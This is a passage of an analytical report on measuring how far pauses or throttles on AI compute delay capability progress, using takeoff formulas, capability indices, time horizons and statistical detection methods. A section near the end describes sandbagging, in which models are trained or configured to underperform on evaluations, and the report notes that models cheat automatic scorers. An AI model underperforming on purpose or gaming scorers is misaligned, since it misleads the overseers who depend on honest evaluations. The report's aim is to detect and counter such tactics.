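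This range makes a large difference to the predicted delay. If a government caps training runs at a tenth of the compute needed for some dangerous capability, developers can reach that capability under the cap in about 25 months at threefold progress a year, and in less than seven months at 60-fold. The opening formula also depends on the rate of progress. For a training run whose compute is halved, it gives a delay of just over three months at threefold progress and about six and a half weeks at 60-fold.

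### A formula for throttling research

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a model better suited to a throttle, because it starts from the share of compute that a developer spends on research. It covers a hypothetical takeoff, the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period, at the rate

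dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the developer's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the extra speed that researchers gain from using a more capable model. The exponent ε determines how strongly research speed depends on compute. Gan sets it at ½, so speed rises with the square root of research compute, and halving the research share reduces speed to about 71% of its previous value.

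The main inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an unrestricted takeoff | 18 months | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Growth of total compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's illustration |
| Exponent on research compute | ½ | Gan's illustration |
| Research share without restrictions | 50% | Gan's illustration |
| Gain in research speed from better models | Tenfold by the end | Gan's illustration |

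To derive the effect of a throttle, Gan moves φ(F) to the left-hand side and adds up both sides over time. The left then gives the total research effort needed to reach a capability level, which is the same with or without the throttle. The right gives the effort accumulated so far. Setting the two paths equal gives the date t at which the throttled developer reaches a level that it would otherwise have reached at t₀:

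t = (1/γ) × ln[1 + M × (e^(γt₀) − 1)], with M = (x₀/x)^ε

Here x₀ is the original research share, x the reduced share, and γ the growth rate of research capacity. Because of the square root, capacity doubles every 12 months when compute doubles every six.

Cutting the research share from 50% to 7.7% gives a slowdown factor M of √(50/7.7), or about 2.55. Over an unrestricted takeoff of 18 months, capacity grows by a factor of 2^(18/12) = 2.83, so e^(γt₀) − 1 is 1.83. Multiplying by 2.55 and adding 1 gives 5.66, or 2^2.5. The throttled takeoff therefore lasts 2.5 doublings of 12 months each and ends at month 30 instead of month 18. Gan chose 7.7% because it produces a delay of exactly one year, so the round number is not evidence that the model is right.

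The same formula gives the delay for other shares:

| Research share | Slowdown factor M | End of takeoff (month) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.41 | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 2.24 | 28.2 | 10.2 |
| 7.7% | 2.55 | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| 5% | 3.16 | 33.1 | 15.1 |

The last row corresponds to the AI Futures Project's compute floors. If we count the capability gains the project expects from safety research, the floors correspond to the 10% row instead, where the delay is about five months shorter.

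A slowdown factor of 2.55 makes the takeoff less than 2.55 times as long, because the developer keeps acquiring chips. The delay builds up gradually. A capability due in month 6 arrives six and a half months late, one due in month 12 arrives ten months late, and the end of the takeoff comes a year late. If the takeoff continued indefinitely, the delay would approach 16 months, which is how long total compute takes to grow 6.5-fold and make up for the smaller share. Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply the same limit when all R&D compute falls by the same factor. An evaluator can use this limit to check an estimate quickly. A lasting cut in the research share should not cause a delay much longer than the time the chip stock takes to grow enough to replace the lost research compute.

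The exponent affects how quickly the delay approaches that limit. With the cut to 7.7%, the takeoff would end at about month 25.5 if ε were ¼, and at month 33 if research speed were proportional to compute. Slower chip growth has a larger effect. If compute doubled only once a year, the takeoff would end at about month 35. Gan also assumes that the rule does not affect how much compute the developer buys, but a developer with a capped research share could try to restore its speed by buying more chips.

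The predicted delay from the month-long halt in the earlier example is small. If the developer sends the freed chips to customers, its R&D compute falls to 70% of its usual level. Under the square-root rule, research then runs at about 84% of normal speed, so the developer is about five days behind at the end of the month. If speed were proportional to compute, it would be nine days behind. Both figures assume that reinforcement learning contributes as much per chip as the developer's other research. They could be far too low if the developer's next model could not proceed without the halted work.

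The model can also represent a time lag by giving researchers the φ of an older AI model. The lag slows them most when capability is rising fastest. Gan finds that a 21-month lag causes a maximum delay of one year, the same as cutting the research share to 7.7%. The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag would cause a shorter delay.

### If AI systems do more of the research

Gan's model already allows better AI to speed up research. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that the unrestricted arrival dates contain all the information about this feedback that the calculation needs. Stronger feedback therefore changes the predicted delay only if it changes those dates. If AI assistance shortened the unrestricted takeoff from 18 months to nine, cutting the research share to 7.7% would cause a delay of 8.4 months instead of 12.

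However, the exponent stays at ½ throughout, and greater automation might change it. Automated researchers could make compute less important by designing better experiments and running fewer of them, or more important by producing far more ideas than the available chips can test. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. More labor can largely replace missing compute if the elasticity is above 1, but extra labor is useless without more compute if it is near 0.

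Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the wages, staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. With raw compute and labor as the inputs, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which implies that the two are good substitutes. But frontier models also became much larger, so each experiment near the frontier needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labor cannot replace experiments at all.

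The two estimates lead to very different predictions. Suppose compute and labor start out equally important, and a curtailment then halves research compute. The loss of research effort relative to the path without a curtailment is as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss with present labor | Loss with ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (good substitutes) | 27% | 11% |
| 1 (in between) | 29% | 29% |
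| Near 0 (labor cannot replace compute) | 50% | 50% |

A large influx of AI researchers would remove most of the effect of the curtailment if compute and labor are good substitutes, but would leave it unchanged if they are not. We cannot tell from the data which is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest that research used several times as much compute as the final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the result if the true ratio were constant, but it could if the true ratio varied.

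Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its AI tools progressed from writing short snippets of code in 2023 to agents that write and edit entire files. METR concluded that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, which is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that progress grows in proportion to compute. AI assistance is an obvious possible cause, but the published evidence does not rule out others, such as better data or an unusually good run of human ideas.

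Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are more cautious. They model progress as a set of loops in which better AI improves research and research improves AI, and multiply the strengths of the links to estimate whether acceleration is self-sustaining. By their rough calculation it is not yet, though the loops appear to be strengthening. They also warn that AI could become better at AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work. In that case, an evaluator who measured only performance on those benchmarks would overestimate how much a curtailment had delayed general progress.

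Compute may not be the only bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that if automation rapidly multiplies the number of AI researchers, the difficulty of coordinating their work may matter much more than it has in the past. If coordination limits research, removing some compute would delay it less than the formulas predict.

The form of the curtailment also becomes more important. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. He expects models that can automate AI research to drive rapid algorithmic progress without any further training. A pause on training alone would let these models continue their research, but a halt to all R&D compute would stop them because they run on that compute.

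## Choosing measures of capability

The formulas predict how late a given level of capability will arrive, so to check them, an evaluator must first decide how to measure that level. The purpose of the curtailment should guide the choice. After incidents like those behind the 2026 pauses, a company might stop only the training that improves hacking skills, and its models' general scores might then rise as usual. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that Epoch's general index leaves out.

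Most proposals concern AI progress in general, for which the main public measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models approach the maximum score and the test can no longer separate them. The ECI avoids this by linking 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Overview* through the models that took more than one of them. It adapts item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

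expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty. On the steeper one, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of capability. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, the same rise takes about 35 points. The best ECI score has climbed by 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data since September 2024. At that pace, the frontier would cross the useful range of ARC-AGI in 11 months and that of WeirdML in two and a half years.

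Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the benchmark scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The units are arbitrary, but a 10-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, a five-point gain roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon.

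Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals five and a half months of frontier progress. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, so the index does not show which of the two was more capable. GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 167 in September. Recent models' scores probably share some of their error because they depend on many of the same difficult benchmarks, so an evaluator can probably estimate the difference between two of these scores more precisely than either score alone.

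Old scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole model when new results arrive. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. That difference equals about ten days of frontier progress, slightly more than the five-to-nine-day delay that the formulas predicted for a month-long halt in reinforcement learning. An evaluator should take all scores from the same edition.

Some of the benchmark scores used in the index come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones, although Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects independent results. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index may understate how far ahead of them a leading company is, and therefore how much a pause by that company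 would delay the frontier.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), with 50% as the standard success rate. It times people with relevant expertise on each task, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours then has four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance, of succeeding on a three-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so an evaluator must state the success rate with every horizon.

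In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at four months, so that interval spans 15 months of progress. METR needs some tasks that a model fails to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the suite. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

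Cheating adds further uncertainty, because a model may satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, and METR must decide how to treat such runs. Depending on that decision, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. At the recent pace of progress, the lowest and highest values are at least a year and a half apart.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. A developer could seem to speed up or slow down because its models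 had entered a different part of the range.

METR revised its measure in November 2026, adding tasks that would take humans far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, which Newsroom America describes in a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

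This weakness matters for the choice of measure because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer. A halt to reinforcement learning might noticeably slow progress on coding tasks but have little effect on research judgment. Someone who tracked only automatically scored tasks could then overestimate how much the halt delayed AI progress overall.

Critics also consider the original tasks a poor guide to real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes, and that METR's sample of human testers was small and biased. These are serious objections to using the horizon to predict when AI will replace workers. They matter less when comparing one developer's models before and after a pause, as long as the tasks stay the same and the pause does not change which skills the developer trains.

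### Saturated tests and different test conditions

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows how quickly a difficult test can stop being useful. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. Epoch AI had corrected and reduced the problem set in between, so the two scores come from slightly different tests, but the newer version has no room left to measure a stronger model. If a pause had begun that September, a later score of 98% would not have shown whether capability had stayed the same or risen a great deal.

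A developer's high score may also depend on its model's familiarity with the test material. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The rebuilt version restored room for improvement, but older models would have to take it before anyone could use it to measure progress.

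Scores also depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools during a test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% on the same puzzles with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, while the other shows more of what OpenAI's complete product can do. A researcher who used one before a pause and the other afterwards would mistake the change of software for progress. Epoch AI says that its own work needs better infrastructure for like-for-like comparison, among other improvements.

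### Internal and released models

Public benchmarks mostly cover released models, and companies may be using stronger ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had finished between July and October 2026. When METR published its report on November 5, the oldest had gone at least three months without a public score.

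Including the newest internal models raised the estimated speed of progress. METR put Anthropic's recent speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate without those models was about 1.7. He concedes that from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its usual pace.

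METR's figure uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Hugo Bowne's site, explains that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because few results connect the internal and public tests. An evaluator can compare growth rates within each index but cannot place an internal Anthropic score on Epoch AI's chart.

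Internal and released models also respond to a curtailment at different times. Suppose a developer plans to finish training a model on June 1 and release it on September 1:

| What happens | Training ends | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | June 1 | September 1 |
| Training stops for the month of April | July 1 | October 1 |
| Release moves back by a month | June 1 | October 1 |
| Training stops for April, and the developer shortens testing by a month | July 1 | September 1 |

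The training pause does not affect public scores until September, five months after it began. A release delay affects them as soon as the planned release date passes, even if the developer decided on the delay only the day before. By October the public data look the same in both cases, although only the pause delayed the developer's own frontier. In the last case, the public data show no delay.

IFP recommends that companies disclose how much better their internal models perform than their public ones. Disclosing when training ended would be just as useful. A rule that delays the use of new models in research also requires the date when the company's researchers began using the model. The AI Futures Project expects that its nine-month lag would probably reverse the usual order, with the public getting each model before the company could use it for AI research.

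### Companies' own measures of research automation

If the aim is to slow AI systems that build other AI systems, it seems natural to measure how much of that work they do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The percentage depends on where Anthropic draws the line between leading and assisting, so a small change in that definition could move it without any change in the work.

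Employees' impressions are even less reliable. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model told METR that the model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. The company's measured progress had only become about twice as fast. Both figures can be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments. But the 12-fold figure came from informal polls and interviews, in which people had to imagine doing the same work without AI. It is a poor guide to how much progress would be lost if the company lost access to the model.

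Companies also have reasons to prefer certain answers, since high automation figures may impress investors and low ones may keep regulators away. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to argue that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's tests, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These figures are somewhat credible because companies rarely gain from making their products look worse, but outsiders still cannot check how the companies selected and scored the work.

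Outside experiments avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that this difference arose because better researchers had the better model. However, this was a pilot with one narrow task, and it had no group working without AI.

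METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher would produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI gives better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The measure puts labor, AI and compute costs in the same unit, but the human cost figures come largely from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

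### Making a system look weaker

Developers normally want high scores, but they would gain from low ones under a limit on capability or under compute floors that tighten as capability rises. A company could train its model to fail tests of AI research while keeping the skill for internal use, which is known as sandbagging. Without any special training, it could also submit an earlier version of the model, restrict the model's reasoning time or choose a poor harness. The two ARC-AGI-3 results show that the harness alone can change a score by 37 percentage points.

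Private tests would make deception harder, because a company could not train its model to fail specific problems that the company had never seen. They would also expose models that had been tuned to public benchmarks. But a company could still teach its model to underperform on anything that resembled a test of AI research. To counter this, the AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on research tasks. If the model already has the skill, its score should jump after very little training. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

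Both checks require access that running a public benchmark does not. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist made METR more confident in the results. A dishonest company could give false answers, so under a binding limit auditors should be able to select the model themselves, set its reasoning budget, and compare its test results with its performance in the company's daily work.

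### What to fix before a pause begins

After seeing the results, an evaluator with several measures could choose whichever one supports a preferred conclusion. To prevent this, the evaluator should name the main outcome and the scoring rules before the pause. With inside access, the best main outcome is the score of the developer's strongest internal model, dated by when its training ended. Without access, it has to be the score of the strongest released model, and the evaluator must wait for the affected models to be released.

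| Measure | Rules to settle in advance | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| ECI-style score of the best internal model | Benchmarks, harness and reasoning budget; the date training ended | Closest to what a training pause affects |
| Public ECI score of the best released model | One edition for all comparisons; the release date | Independent of the developer, and reveals release delays |
| Time horizon at 50% and 80% success | Treatment of cheating; enough tasks that current models fail | Has a concrete unit and does not depend on the ECI's scale |
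| Private tests with recent material | An outside body that holds the problems and renews them | Makes tuning and sandbagging harder |
| Research speed on a fixed task | Random assignment of models; equal working time | Tests the effect on AI research without relying on employees' impressions |
| The dangerous skill that prompted the pause | A score on that skill alone | A general index may not register it |

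Automation percentages and staff surveys can help explain a result but should not decide it. The evaluator should keep access to older models, because some of these tests will saturate and need replacing. The evaluator can put scores from before and after the pause on the same scale only if some models are run on both the old test and the new one.

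## Estimating what would have happened without the pause

Once a paused developer has released its next models and their scores are known, an evaluator still needs to estimate when the developer would have reached those scores without the pause to work out the delay. The evaluator can extend the trend from before the pause or study developers that did not pause. Doing both is preferable because the two methods fail for different reasons.

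### Extending the earlier trend

Record scores on the ECI have risen almost in a straight line since late 2024. An evaluator can fit a line to the scores from before the pause and see how far later scores fall below it. Statisticians call this an interrupted time series. The usual model is

score = b₀ + b₁t + b₂P + b₃P(t − t*) + error

Here t is the release date in years, and t* is the date from which the pause could affect releases. P equals 0 before t* and 1 afterwards.

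| Coefficient | Meaning | After a short halt | Under a lasting throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Score on the trend line at the start of the data | No effect | No effect |
| b₁ | Points gained per year before the pause | No effect | No effect |
| b₂ | Sudden change in level at t* | Negative | Near zero |
| b₃ | Change in the yearly gain after t* | Zero, or positive if progress rebounds | Negative |

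A model released at date t after the pause is late by

delay = −[b₂ + b₃(t − t*)] / b₁

Suppose the ECI normally rises by 15 points a year. If scores drop 2.5 points below that trend and then rise at the old pace, every later model is two months late. If the yearly gain also falls to 12 points, the delay grows to 4.4 months after a year.

The date t* should be later than the day training stopped, because models that finished training earlier may still be awaiting release. If the evaluator counts them as affected, their normal scores will make the drop look smaller than it is.

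The trend can also be curved. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch's researchers fitted each curve to early data and checked how well it predicted later scores, mainly over the following six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the test. An evaluator could use this test to choose a curve before a pause begins.

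On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, the best predictor had the same structure as the model above, with one line for older AI models and another for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The second line started higher and was two to three times as steep. However, several accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well, so it remained unclear how fast capabilities were growing.

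Uncertainty about the pace of progress is large compared with the effect of most pauses. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI rose 15.5 points a year after early 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Projections from the same starting point at 13 and 18 points a year differ by five points after a year, which is about four months of progress at the estimated pace.

An evaluator with inside access can also use the training schedules and performance forecasts that the developer wrote before it considered pausing. These contain information that public trends don't, but the evaluator should check how often earlier schedules slipped.

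### Comparing the developer with others

A trend line cannot separate the effect of a pause from anything else that happened at the same time, such as a chip shortage. Developers that kept training would have experienced the same shortage, so an evaluator can subtract their progress:

effect = (change at the paused developer) − (average change at the others)

If the paused developer gains five points over six months and the other developers gain 7.5, the estimated effect of the pause is −2.5 points, or two months of delay at the other developers' rate of progress. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that all the developers would have gained the same amount without the pause.

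A synthetic control makes this assumption more plausible. The evaluator gives each comparison developer a weight, such as 60% for one and 40% for another, so that the weighted average of their scores follows the paused developer's scores as closely as possible before the pause. Once the pause begins, the same weighted average estimates what the paused developer's scores would have been without it.

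A weighted average of other developers' scores works poorly for a clear leader, because it cannot exceed the highest score in it. In late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in Epoch AI's data, while the best released model from any other developer, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 155.9. No set of weights could have matched OpenAI's score. The evaluator could add a constant to the average, but this assumes that OpenAI's lead would have stayed the same.

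There are also very few developers to compare. Epoch AI counts only five especially compute-rich frontier developers, which leaves four for comparison if one pauses. Researchers usually test whether an effect could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each comparison developer as if it had paused. With four comparison developers, the paused company would show the largest drop one time in five by chance, so even the clearest result would miss the usual 5% standard, which requires at least 19 comparison developers. The five developers also differ widely. At the end of 2025, xAI probably had less than half as much compute as OpenAI.

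Rivals can also gain from a pause. Developers rent much of their compute, sometimes from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. If a paused company gave up rented chips, a competitor could rent them. Suppose the pause lowers the company's score by 2.5 points and the extra chips raise its rivals' scores by one point. Comparing the company with its rivals would then show an effect of 3.5 points, overstating the harm to the company by 40%.

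The comparison can also understate the effect of a pause, because methods spread between developers. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by the end of February 2025 DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released their own, according to Epoch AI's list of models. Nobody knows how much these companies relied on OpenAI's example, but a pause that delayed OpenAI's models might have delayed theirs too. If OpenAI had lost 2.5 points and its rivals had lost 1, the comparison would have shown a loss of only 1.5 points. If every developer had paused, there would have been no comparison group.

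Neither method shows directly what happened to the industry's frontier, which is the maximum of all developers' scores. OpenAI set ten of the 13 ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, Google two and Anthropic one. We can estimate how much the frontier depended on OpenAI by removing its models from Epoch AI's table and looking for the next developer to reach the same scores:

| OpenAI model | Score | Released | First model from another developer to match it | Gap |
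|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | December 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 16, 2026 | 18 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | March 5, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 14 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | April 23, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 7 weeks |

Even a permanent halt at OpenAI would have delayed the last of these levels by only seven weeks if its rivals had behaved exactly as they did. The gaps are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro in early February, and if it had scored slightly higher, the first gap would have been eight weeks instead of 18.

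If record scores arrive on schedule after a pause, that may therefore only mean that another company set them.

### The smallest delay that would show

At 15 ECI points a year, a complete stop costs 1.25 points a month, or 7.5 points in six months. Scores also scatter around the trend for reasons that have nothing to do with a pause. If the evaluator knows the trend exactly and compares n₁ releases from before the pause with n₂ from after it, the smallest shift that the study could reliably detect is

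minimum detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scatter. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. With a scatter of 1.5 points and six independent releases on each side, the result is 2.8 × 1.5 × 0.577, or about 2.4 points. The minimum detectable delay is therefore about two months.

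The real scatter is slightly smaller than this illustrative value. The 13 record-setting models have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around Epoch AI's trend line, which lowers the minimum detectable delay to about a month and a half.

But the evaluator also has to estimate the trend from the same few releases, which makes the calculation too optimistic. A drop after the pause looks much like a trend that was a little flatter all along, and a short series cannot easily distinguish the two. With six evenly spaced releases on each side, having to estimate the slope doubles the minimum detectable delay:

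| Releases before and after | Trend | Scatter of 1.5 points | Scatter of 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Known exactly | 2.4 points (1.9 months) | 1.9 points (1.6 months) |
| 6 and 6 | Estimated | 4.9 points (3.9 months) | 3.9 points (3.1 months) |
| 13 and 6 | Estimated | 3.5 points (2.8 months) | 2.8 points (2.2 months) |
| 24 and 24 | Estimated | 2.4 points (1.9 months) | 1.9 points (1.6 months) |

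The third row is the most realistic for public data, since it uses all 13 record-setting models. The last row shows that the evaluator would need four times as many releases to make up for not knowing the trend. These figures depend on the trend being a straight line that would have kept the same slope without the pause. They are also based on the normal distribution, and correcting for small samples would raise them by 7–14%.

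With the third design and a scatter of 1.2 points, an evaluator would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting a one-month stop that fully reached the frontier. For a three-month stop, the chance would be more than nine in ten.

The evaluator would also have to wait about ten months for six new releases, since new ECI records have come every 53 days on average since September 2024. An evaluator who can't wait that long could look at the next record alone, but would learn much less. Epoch AI's trend predicts a score of 170 for a record-setting model released on January 1, 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4. The model would have to be more than three months behind the trend to fall below that interval.

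Successive releases may not be independent either. If a company releases several versions of the same underlying model, an unusually good training run will raise all their scores, and six releases may contain little more information than three or four. There is no obvious sign of this in the 13 records, but there are too few to rule it out.

A throttle is harder to detect than a halt because its effect builds gradually. By the same calculation, a throttle with 13 records before it and six after would have to reduce the yearly gain by about two-fifths to be reliably detectable. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, halving a developer's research share initially slows its progress by 29%. The evaluator would probably miss a throttle of that size for at least ten months, even if it applied to every developer.

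The best way to improve detection is to measure more often. An embedded evaluator could score internal models every few weeks instead of waiting for releases. These scores would add less information than scores from the same number of unrelated models, because each model would be a slightly later version of the one before. But the evaluator would know when training stopped and restarted.

### How soon changes in the trend become visible

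*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested how quickly the statistical method behind the ECI could detect a change in the pace of progress. The researchers generated artificial model scores in which progress suddenly sped up, estimated capabilities from those scores, and fitted two connected lines to the estimates, with the bend at whichever date gave the best fit. They counted the acceleration as detected if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

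With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. When Ho and colleagues raised the noise from half to four times their baseline level, detection took about four times as long.

The speed came with many false alarms. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. The researchers recommend using it to flag possible changes for investigation. An evaluator of a pause could run a similar check by applying the chosen method to earlier dates on which nobody paused. If the method often reports a pause on those dates, it needs a stricter threshold.

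Ho and colleagues did not simulate slowdowns, but their results suggest roughly how long one would take to detect. Doubling the pace adds 15 points a year to the normal path and a complete stop removes 15, so a stop should take about as long to detect as a doubling, if it lasts that long. A throttle that halves the pace removes only half as much. Even this fairly sensitive method usually takes more than a month to detect a doubling, so a one-month pause would usually end before it could be detected.

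The acceleration of 2024 took much longer to establish. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year around April 8, 2024, using data up to December 2025, 20 months later. Even then, the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. When Epoch resampled the data, a line with a bend did better than a single straight line 80–90% of the time, depending on how strictly the extra complexity was penalized.

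The 20 months include time when nobody had run this test, so they do not show how early the change could have been detected. METR had already noticed a possible acceleration in its time horizons in early 2025, but the early evidence was weak. According to Ho and colleagues, someone who extended the old trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's models. Their method put the speed-up at 1.95 times, just under the twofold threshold they had set, so under a strict reading it did not detect the acceleration.

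By December 2025, the acceleration had added about 12 points to the frontier. A six-month stop would leave the frontier 7.5 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and that gap would not grow afterward. The stop would be easier to detect than the acceleration in one respect, because the evaluator would already know its date.

### US chip export controls on China

US export controls on advanced AI chips are the nearest real case of a lasting throttle on one group of developers. The United States began restricting sales to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Chinese developers have had less access to the best chips than their American competitors, who have not faced the same limits. This looks like a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control create something like a treated group and a comparison group.

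Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time came from the United States.

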